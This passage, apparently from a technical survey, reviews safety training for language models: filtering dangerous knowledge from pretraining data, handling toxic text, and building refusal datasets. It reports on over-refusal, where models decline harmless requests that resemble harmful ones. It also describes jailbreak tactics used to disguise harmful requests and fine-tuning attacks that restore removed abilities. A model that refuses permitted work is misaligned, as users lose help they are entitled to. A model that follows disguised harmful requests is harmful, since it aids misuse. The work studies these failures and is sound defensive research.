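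They therefore used the small model alone. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop in science, mathematics, code or prose. The model knew little about weapons to begin with, however, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of what the same filter would do to a stronger one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge. They also don't say whether Anthropic uses this filter for the Claude models it releases.

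### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may still want a filtered model to refuse dangerous requests, if only to stop it from inventing answers. Filtering may make this harder to teach. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, and so harder to train to respond to it properly.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models in the same way to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The token-removal model then refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

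Their explanation is that token removal makes the decision easier, because the model only has to tell words it has learned from words it hasn't. Toxicity is harder to recognise because a toxic sentence consists mostly of familiar words. In a further experiment that supports this account, a simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's, but it was worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore struggle to make such a model refuse questions about one filtered topic and answer questions about another.

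The account may also explain why document filtering did worse, though Rathi and Radford did not test this. A document filter leaves medical words in the documents it keeps, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is less clear.

### Filtering by virus family

Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so Maiwald and colleagues could vary the breadth of their filter much more exactly than is possible with text, where a document's topic has to be inferred. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

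The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the database entries, 42 times as many as the narrowest, but it damaged the 650-million-parameter model's predictions of viral sequences only 1.6 times as much. The extra strictness barely affected performance on other proteins, because learning about viral proteins had helped the models little with those. Medicine and biology overlap more, so a broad text filter is likely to do more harm to a model's other abilities.

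The researchers also tested whether the models could rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

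These averages are a poor guide to any particular virus. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's decline in performance at predicting viral sequences. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. Filtering barely changed predictions about mutations in the influenza family.

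Further training on the missing sequences reversed the damage with little compute at every model size, but larger models needed more. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations to recover its predictions of viral sequences, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for the 650-million-parameter model. The larger model learned faster from each step but had a wider gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Among Rathi and Radford's text models, by contrast, larger ones needed less further training relative to their pretraining.

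The largest filtered model also recovered part of its lost skill without seeing any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned it on measurements of non-viral mutations, its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, evidently because what it had learned about mutations in general also applied to viruses. The increase closed 63% of the original gap, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

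### Which abilities a filter can remove

Hacking probably depends even more on general skills. A person who can find and fix a mistake in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one, and a developer can't remove ordinary programming from a model meant to write code.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also trained a version without these cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the scores.

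| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts prevented less than 10 points of that gain. But they doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, so the effect may be larger on harder tasks than the headline scores suggest. Even so, the released model is far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

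This is not a clean test of filtering before pretraining, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. It therefore started with K3's considerable knowledge of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, though well behind the leading American models. Removing the material from K3's pretraining data as well might have had a larger effect, but a developer would have to retrain the model from scratch to find out.

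Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the limits of hacking ability. On its own test, the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it, but the model ranked higher on other tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to attack. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest range. Even with the cuts, the release therefore made a higher level of hacking ability available to anyone who can run the model.

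OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that filtering can fail by removing too little, even when the target is factual knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this had made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not be mistaken for ignorance. The two models did about equally well on biology.

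Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. They also see a possible benefit, since an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the biology data. But they describe the two models as differing in the halved datasets, so the comparison shows little about the weapons filter itself. A model can learn many of the same facts from the half that remains, especially if they appear in several documents. OpenAI has not published how much text the weapons filter removed or how strict its threshold was, so outside researchers can't tell whether a stricter filter would have worked.

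## Deciding what to do with toxic and abusive text

A developer who finds abusive pages in the training data can delete them, leave them unchanged, rewrite them, or label them as harmful. The main reason to delete them is that a base model learns to continue abuse like any other text. But most developers also want the finished model to recognise abuse, for example to moderate a forum or detect hateful requests. A model trained on very little abuse may be worse at this, and may also be harder to train not to write it.

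### Producing abuse and recognising it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 that excluded pages above different toxicity scores. Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at identifying toxicity. The models that identified it best were trained on a version that excluded the least toxic pages instead.

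Filtering also affected the models' answers to questions that had nothing to do with toxicity.

| Pages kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|
| 98% | +0.2 |
| 95% | −0.7 |
| 86% | −1.2 |
| 76% | −2.0 |
| 61% | −2.7 |
| 92%, with the least toxic pages removed | +1.7 |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from having less text to train on. That is probably not the whole explanation, because scores rose by 1.2 when they removed 27% of pages for low quality instead. Toxicity filters can also remove good writing. In the Pile, another training collection, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, but also some of the best-written text.

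Labelling avoids this loss. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had a classifier score every sentence in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned what both kinds of sentence look like, and the researchers started its output with the "good" marker so that it would produce the good kind. In models with 124 million parameters, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting toxic documents also reduced toxicity, but labelling gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

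The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier flags. Labelling also gives little protection against misuse of an open-weight model, since anyone running it can begin the prompt with the "bad" marker. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes that other researchers got good results by labelling only a fraction of the data.

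### Adding abuse on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added abusive text to a clean collection. Their reasoning starts from the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*,

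where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If abuse is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from abuse would then disturb those concepts too. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

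They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small, fully open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified toxic text slightly better in the 25% version than in the version trained without 4chan.

The researchers mainly tested whether they could reduce the toxicity afterwards. They tried a prompt asking for respectful text, two kinds of fine-tuning, and steering, which shifts the activity of 30 parts of the network away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

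| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments it was less toxic, though SFT made only a small difference. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share by experiment.

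Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. It raised the 4chan model's average loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and the clean model's from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because their losses were then almost the same. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3).

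The first row of the table also matters for an open-weight release, because steering happens while the model runs and anyone running it can leave steering out. Without steering, the model is more toxic than if the developer had never added 4chan data. DPO is harder to avoid because it changes the weights, but the study did not test whether further fine-tuning would reverse it.

### Rewriting abuse and teaching refusals early

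In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues scored documents from 0, suitable for everyone, to 5, which covers hate speech, violent threats and instructions for illegal acts. They trained a small classifier on a sample scored by an OpenAI model. They then ran the classifier alongside Qwen 2.5 7B and used the higher of the two scores, to reduce the amount of harmful text they missed.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B turn documents scored 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. The caption of a postcard showing a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

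Finally, they inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text, making up 5% of its length. A search procedure can use this marker to steer the model away from harm as it writes. At each step, the procedure discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and all received refusal training after pretraining. At that point they almost never complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems and tested them again.

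| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With harm markers added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model was never trained on harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it. But their strictest filter removed much more than abuse. The scoring guide gave one point for mild swearing or a mention of alcohol, and two for a passing reference to political or religious beliefs. The 43.8% result therefore comes from a model trained on little text about any sensitive subject, and a narrower filter might have done better.

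The timing of the markers also mattered. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

The additions had little effect on general ability. The average score across nine tests was 42.8% for the unfiltered model and 42.9% for the model with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal, but its test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful found no increase.

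### Why filtering may work better for facts

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering out biology papers produced a fairly durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues investigated by attacking some of Maini's models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour also succeeded in eliciting it from them.

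O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, but that this applies only to propensities, such as being abusive or trying to help with a crime. Precise scientific facts are different because they come from only a small share of the training documents, which a filter can remove.

Later work on another propensity fits this explanation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined how text about AI in the training data affects whether a model behaves badly. Adding positive synthetic text helped. Filtering out existing discussion of AI as well helped only slightly more, and that extra benefit shrank after fine-tuning.

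*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that finds the individual tokens in the training data that contribute most to toxicity and suppresses their effect during training. This reduced toxicity by up to 10 times compared with untreated models, and by up to 3 times compared with methods such as DPO. These figures measure how much toxic text a model produces, not how easily someone could train it to be toxic again, so they don't contradict the hypothesis that filtering may make a model less abusive at first but the effect won't last.

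The evidence for that prediction is still indirect, because the biology and toxicity studies used different model sizes, filters, attacks and measures of success. A better test would separately remove abuse and biology from the same training data, then fine-tune the resulting models on equal amounts of each kind of text. It would count against the hypothesis if the model trained without abuse took as long to become abusive as the model trained without biology took to learn biology, or if a few examples were enough to restore detailed scientific knowledge.

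Model size may matter too. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models lost less of their ability to recognise medical text than smaller ones. The experiments by Longpre, Korbak, Li, Maini and their colleagues all used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. If the ability to recognise abuse follows the same pattern, deleting abusive text may harm a large model less than their results suggest.

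### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

A developer needs a classifier to find toxic text before deleting, rewriting or labelling it. Some of the models that Maini and colleagues tried as classifiers made strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harm score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A small Qwen model flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for young children as illegal activity. Such a mistake does little damage if the developer only rewrites the page, but deletion removes the page entirely.

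Errors are more serious when they fall mainly on one group. Li and colleagues listed the 50 words and word fragments closest to the toxic direction in two of their models. The clean model's list included "Gay" and "rapper". The list for the model trained with 4chan included "Jew" and "Jews", insults such as "stupid", and many unrelated fragments. A filter based on either direction could flag pages just for naming a minority, including pages written by its members.

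Dialect can cause similar errors. If annotators mistake a community's everyday slang for abuse, the classifier learns the same mistake and the filter removes that community's ordinary conversation, leaving the model with less of the dialect to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues cite four studies of cultural bias in content moderation, and Korbak and colleagues warn that filtering can amplify existing social biases.

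Even an accurate classifier depends on someone's definition of harm. The worked example in Maini's scoring guide is a call to overthrow a corrupt government, which scores 4 out of 5. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, argues that keyword filters can remove mentions of particular historical events and that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset this way could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

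### The filter used for Apertus

Apertus 1.0 is a fully open model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. To filter toxic text, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The labelled examples covered violence and abuse, as well as bias based on origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. An example counted as toxic if it scored above zero in any category.

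In each language, the filter removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores, regardless of how much toxic text the language contained. This keeps the loss of data predictable. But if 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least four-fifths of the removed documents are harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay in.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also exempted two English collections from the filter, FineWeb-Edu and another educational collection, because the selection of educational pages had already filtered them. FineWeb-Edu supplied all the general English web text for the first 5 trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion training tokens. But Maini and colleagues scored FineWeb-Edu for harm and found documents at every level.

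Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, but its developers filtered for toxicity in only nine. They left the smaller languages unfiltered because there was so little text to begin with. Even Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, had no toxicity filter. People who use the model in these languages therefore get no benefit from the filter.

In an English test, only 0.2% of the finished Apertus models' answers were flagged as toxic. On ToxiGen's test of recognising toxic text, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% and the 70-billion-parameter model 70.3%, below the seven open-weight models in the comparison, which scored between 84.0% and 87.4%. Longpre and colleagues found the same trade-off, but the filter can't be the only cause of the lower scores, because the two Apertus models differ by about ten points.

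Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they filtered the pretraining data because anyone can undo an open-weight model's later safety training and reach dangerous information it has learned. But their toxicity filter detects bias and violence, not dangerous technical text. If the hypothesis about knowledge and propensity is right, they filtered the kind of text whose removal is least likely to have a lasting effect.

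*Apertus 1.5*, from October 2026, kept the same toxicity filters but extended the separate filter for text quality from 20 languages to the 100 with the most text.

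## Writing a refusal policy and building the training examples

People will send the finished model harmful requests whatever the developer removes from the pretraining data, so fine-tuning has to teach the model how to respond. The developer first needs a refusal policy that sets out what the model should decline, and then training examples that apply it. If the policy is vague, the people or models that write the example answers end up deciding what it means.

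### Principles and hazard lists

The Swiss AI Charter, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues published with Apertus 1.0, is a policy of general principles. Its 11 articles fill just over two pages, and most concern matters other than harm, such as accuracy, courtesy and human control. Article 4 contains the main rules on harm and requires the model to refuse requests that involve violence, illegal activity or other dangerous actions, "even if they sound legitimate". If a user shows signs of self-harm, the model should give a clear warning and direct the person to professional help. Article 6 covers licensed fields such as medicine and law, where the model may explain the background but should not advise on a specific case.

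The charter doesn't define these terms. It doesn't name weapons or hacking, or specify whose law determines what is illegal. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) also points out that the charter covers personal data and stereotypes but not copyright.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check and had an opinion, 98.9% agreed with Article 4. But respondents rated whole articles and saw no borderline requests, so the survey is evidence that they support preventing harm, but it doesn't show which borderline requests they would want a chatbot to refuse.

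Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, instead used a list of 13 categories of harm in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They needed it to generate and label examples, so it contains no advice on what a refusal should include or how to weigh conflicting values. Unlike the charter, *WildGuard* also lists ten kinds of harmless request that resemble harmful ones, including requests that use words with two meanings (as in "killing" a computer process), requests for definitions, and questions about historical events.

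A hazard list is easier to turn into training data, because a developer can generate a fixed number of requests for each category, but principles are easier to apply to a request that nobody foresaw. The two can also lead to different answers. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a training set with 13 risk categories of its own. The paper's examples of harmful requests include one to diagnose a psychotic disorder from someone's symptoms. A model trained on WildJailbreak learns to refuse that request, whereas under Article 6 of the charter, the model should explain the subject and suggest seeing a doctor.

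People also disagree about what is harmful, even when they have a list to work from. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each item in their test set, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a request was harmful.

### How the charter reaches the model

Only 226 of the roughly 4.2 million examples in Apertus's SFT data were based on the charter. It had more influence at the next stage, when the open-weight model Qwen3-32B read the full text and rated possible answers from 1 to 9. The final score was

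Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), for *k* from 1 to 9,

where *p*(*k*) is the probability that the judge assigned to rating *k*. If it gave 6 and 8 equal probability, the answer scored 7.

The charter judge rated answers to about 73,000 requests. A classifier had labelled some of these as ideologically controversial, and the team added others from a collection of toxic prompts and a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects. A general-purpose reward model, which did not use the charter, scored the answers to the other 381,000 or so. A request for help with a burglary would probably not count as ideologically controversial, so unless the toxic prompts included many such requests, Article 4 may have had little effect on how Apertus learned to handle plainly criminal requests. *Apertus 1.5* added a separate stage of charter training, but only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

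### Borderline requests and the wording of refusals

Dual-use requests can serve harmless or harmful purposes. A worried parent might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but so might someone who wants to hurt people. Under Article 5 of the charter, the model should be open about conflicts between values and choose the least invasive option that still achieves the essential aim. In this case, the model could explain which products to keep apart and why, without giving quantities.

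When the Apertus team tested its model by hand before release, the testers paired each risk with an ability that the model should keep. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the model should still be able to write fiction that includes them and answer general science questions. A refusal policy could use the same format to show the people writing training examples which requests the model should refuse and which it should answer.

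Which requests a model should refuse also depends on where people use it. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) compares a civics tutor with a public-sector assistant. Both should answer factual questions about an election, but either might need to refuse to write targeted propaganda about it. Standard hazard lists often can't express this distinction. For example, the elections category in Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, covers only false information about how elections work, so it can miss targeted propaganda.

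A refusal also has to be consistent. The WildJailbreak team found that Tulu2Mix, an existing fine-tuning set, contained answers that began by refusing and then complied. They used keywords to find and remove all the refusals in the set, because a model can't learn to refuse consistently from contradictory examples.

Stock phrases cause a different problem. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that distinct two-word sequences made up only 4.8% of all two-word sequences in WildJailbreak's safety answers, compared with 20.5% in general fine-tuning data. They argue that models memorise a standard apology and then produce it for any request that looks suspicious. One small Llama model refused to help a student who asked how to "smash" an exam.

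### Collecting requests

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and two other universities built WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 requests and answers. The requests fall into four types, one for each combination of plain or disguised wording with harmful or harmless intent.

| Type of request | Pairs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | Refuses |
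| Plain, harmless | 50,050 | Helps |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | Refuses |
| Disguised, harmless | 78,706 | Helps |

OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the plain requests. The harmless ones use alarming words or involve sensitive subjects. One example is a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi.

For the disguised requests, the researchers studied how real users try to get around refusals. They had GPT-4 identify the tactics in flagged conversations from two public chat logs, and it found about 5,700 distinct kinds. GPT-4 and the open-weight model Mixtral then rewrote each plain request using two to seven tactics. Two filters removed harmful rewrites that were off topic or no longer risky. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and each disguised harmful request received the refusal already written for its plain version.

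To see what each type contributes, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful, succeeded | Disguised harmful, succeeded | Plain harmless, refused | Disguised harmless, refused |
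|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |

Training on plain examples did little to protect the model against disguised requests, and training on disguised examples only partly protected it against plain ones. Without the harmless examples in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, apparently because it had learned to recognise the disguise rather than the harm. The effect on plain harmless requests was tiny, a difference between 8.8% and 10.0%, or three requests out of 250.

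The results for disguised requests probably look better than they should, because the researchers used the same procedure to make the test and the training data. On a separate set of jailbreaks written by people, 14% still succeeded after training on all four types, down from 66% without safety data.

### Writing and checking the answers

Rao and colleagues used their 13 categories to build the WildGuardMix dataset. They made it to train a guard model, but developers also use the dataset for refusal training. Its training set contains 48,783 requests without answers and 37,976 with answers. Some requests are synthetic, some come from real users, and some were written by annotators for earlier safety datasets, so they expose a model to a wider range of phrasing than synthetic requests alone.

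For each synthetic request that they paired with answers, Rao and colleagues had a group of language models write both a refusal and an answer that complied. Training a guard model requires both kinds of answer, but a developer who wants to teach a model to refuse has to select the right answer for each request or write a new one, because training on the whole set would also teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

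Models don't always follow an instruction to refuse or comply, so Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the answers and recategorised any that didn't match the instruction. On a sample of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 95% of the time on whether the answer was a refusal, 92% on whether the request was harmful, and 82% on whether the answer was harmful. A judge like this is therefore likely to make more mistakes about harm than about refusal.

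CoCoNot, a synthetic dataset that Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, covers danger and other reasons not to comply. A request may leave out necessary information, ask for something nobody can know, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The right response is often a question or a correction. If a user asks which shares will rise next year, for example, the model should explain that nobody can know.

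### Keeping the tests separate

Test questions that end up in the training data make a model look safer than it is. Ettinger and colleagues removed an Olmo 3 training example if it contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also looked for shared eight-token sequences, then discarded a training example if the overlapping text covered more than half of the test question. Their method caught hundreds of translated test problems. In the pair they published, one instruction was in English and the other in Urdu, but both problems contained the same formula. Harmful requests usually contain no formula, so the method would probably miss most translated safety tests.

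Two datasets can also resemble each other without sharing any text. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix both draw on the chat log WildChat, and the same tool generated the disguised requests in each. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that training on one may therefore raise scores on the other. To find out by how much, the researchers selected 412 WildJailbreak requests that shared little wording with WildGuardMix and used tactics absent from it. Their detector did only modestly worse on these than on the full test.

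### The loss and the mix

In SFT, the model reads the request but learns to predict only the answer. For a request *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁).

Training on a harmful request therefore teaches the model to write the refusal, not the request. If every example were a refusal, the model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. The general examples and the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones prevent this by penalising the model for refusing when it should help.

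The number of refusals can be a poor guide to their weight in training. In an invented example, 5% of the answers are refusals with an average of 60 tokens, and the other answers average 600. If every token counts equally, the refusals' share of the loss is weighted at

(0.05 × 60) / (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 600) = 0.5%.

The imbalance can be greater in a reasoning model, whose answers to mathematics problems may run to thousands of tokens.

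### The Olmo 3 recipe

Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a useful example because it is fully open. It comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Training for both used CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The Think SFT row gives the amounts for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | All examples | Safety share |
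|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, SFT | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think, preference training | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Instruct, SFT | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, preference training | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

Reinforcement learning came last, using about 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 for Instruct. Ettinger and colleagues list no safety dataset among the sources of these prompts, although the general chat prompts may have included some harmful requests.

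For Think, the team reused the safety requests from an earlier Allen Institute project, Tülu 3, and had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers. They then filtered out examples with unsuitable licences, unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition, mentions of other developers, and Chinese political values. None of the filters they list checks whether R1 refused the harmful requests. If it sometimes complied, Olmo 3 may have learned to do the same. After SFT, the Think models scored well below the Instruct models on safety tests, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to R1's answers.

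The Instruct model started from the Think model after SFT and was then trained on answers without reasoning. The team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly including WildJailbreak's original refusals, with new ones from GPT-4.1.

To decide on the mix, the team started with 100,000 general examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and tested the resulting models. With safety data, the average score on general tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in the Think experiments but fell from 29.0 to 27.0 in the Instruct experiments, mostly because the score on a coding test dropped from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding data on following precise instructions lowered the coding score almost as much, so the drop probably occurred because other material diluted the code, not because refusals are especially harmful to programming.

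*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that safety examples were "generally orthogonal" to the rest of its SFT data, meaning they had little effect on other skills. The Olmo results are consistent with this as long as safety data is only a small part of the mix, as it was in the final recipe.

### How many safety examples a model needs

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training mix, made Llama models much less likely to follow harmful instructions. With too many safety examples, the models started refusing harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The largest mix in the study had 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 general ones.

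*WildTeaming at Scale* tested much larger numbers of safety examples. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 of them to respond properly more than 95% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. Part of the reason is that the test included disguised requests, which require more varied training. A few hundred examples may teach a model to refuse obvious requests, but not to recognise the same requests in disguise.

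Liu and colleagues varied the share of safety data from 0% to 100% when training Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. It refused 63% of harmless lookalike requests with no safety data, 74% with a 10% share, 84% with 40% and 97% with 100%. The trend supports the warning from 2023, but it is strange that the model refused most harmless requests even before any safety training. A model in the WildJailbreak experiments, also trained with a 40% share, refused only 8.8% of requests from the same test, XSTest. The models and data differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that a large share of safety data need not lead to over-refusal, at least when half of that data is harmless requests with helpful answers.

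### Pairs on either side of the line

López-Ávila and colleagues at Multiverse Computing tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. They instructed it to refuse about 40,000 harmful requests, checked its responses with the WildGuard model, and used the successful refusals as training data.

On the first attempt, 19.9% of the requests produced no acceptable refusal. Developers often discard such cases, even though the model may need training on them most. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%.

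Training on the completed set raised the refusal rate for political manipulation requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training had covered only politics. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2%. Much of the apparent gain in general safety may therefore come from the model refusing almost anything that looks suspicious.

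The researchers then turned each harmful request into a pair of requests on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. They tested the effect on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful versions refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Harmless versions refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |

With the paired data, the model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. That is a good trade for political questions but might not be one for requests about weapons, where one harmful answer could matter far more than several unnecessary refusals.

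In a separate comparison, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the researchers replaced helpful answers written by other models with Qwen's own. They note that some of their datasets differed in more than one respect, so these experiments don't establish exactly why each change helped. The main results also come from one subject and one model.

### Refusals in other languages

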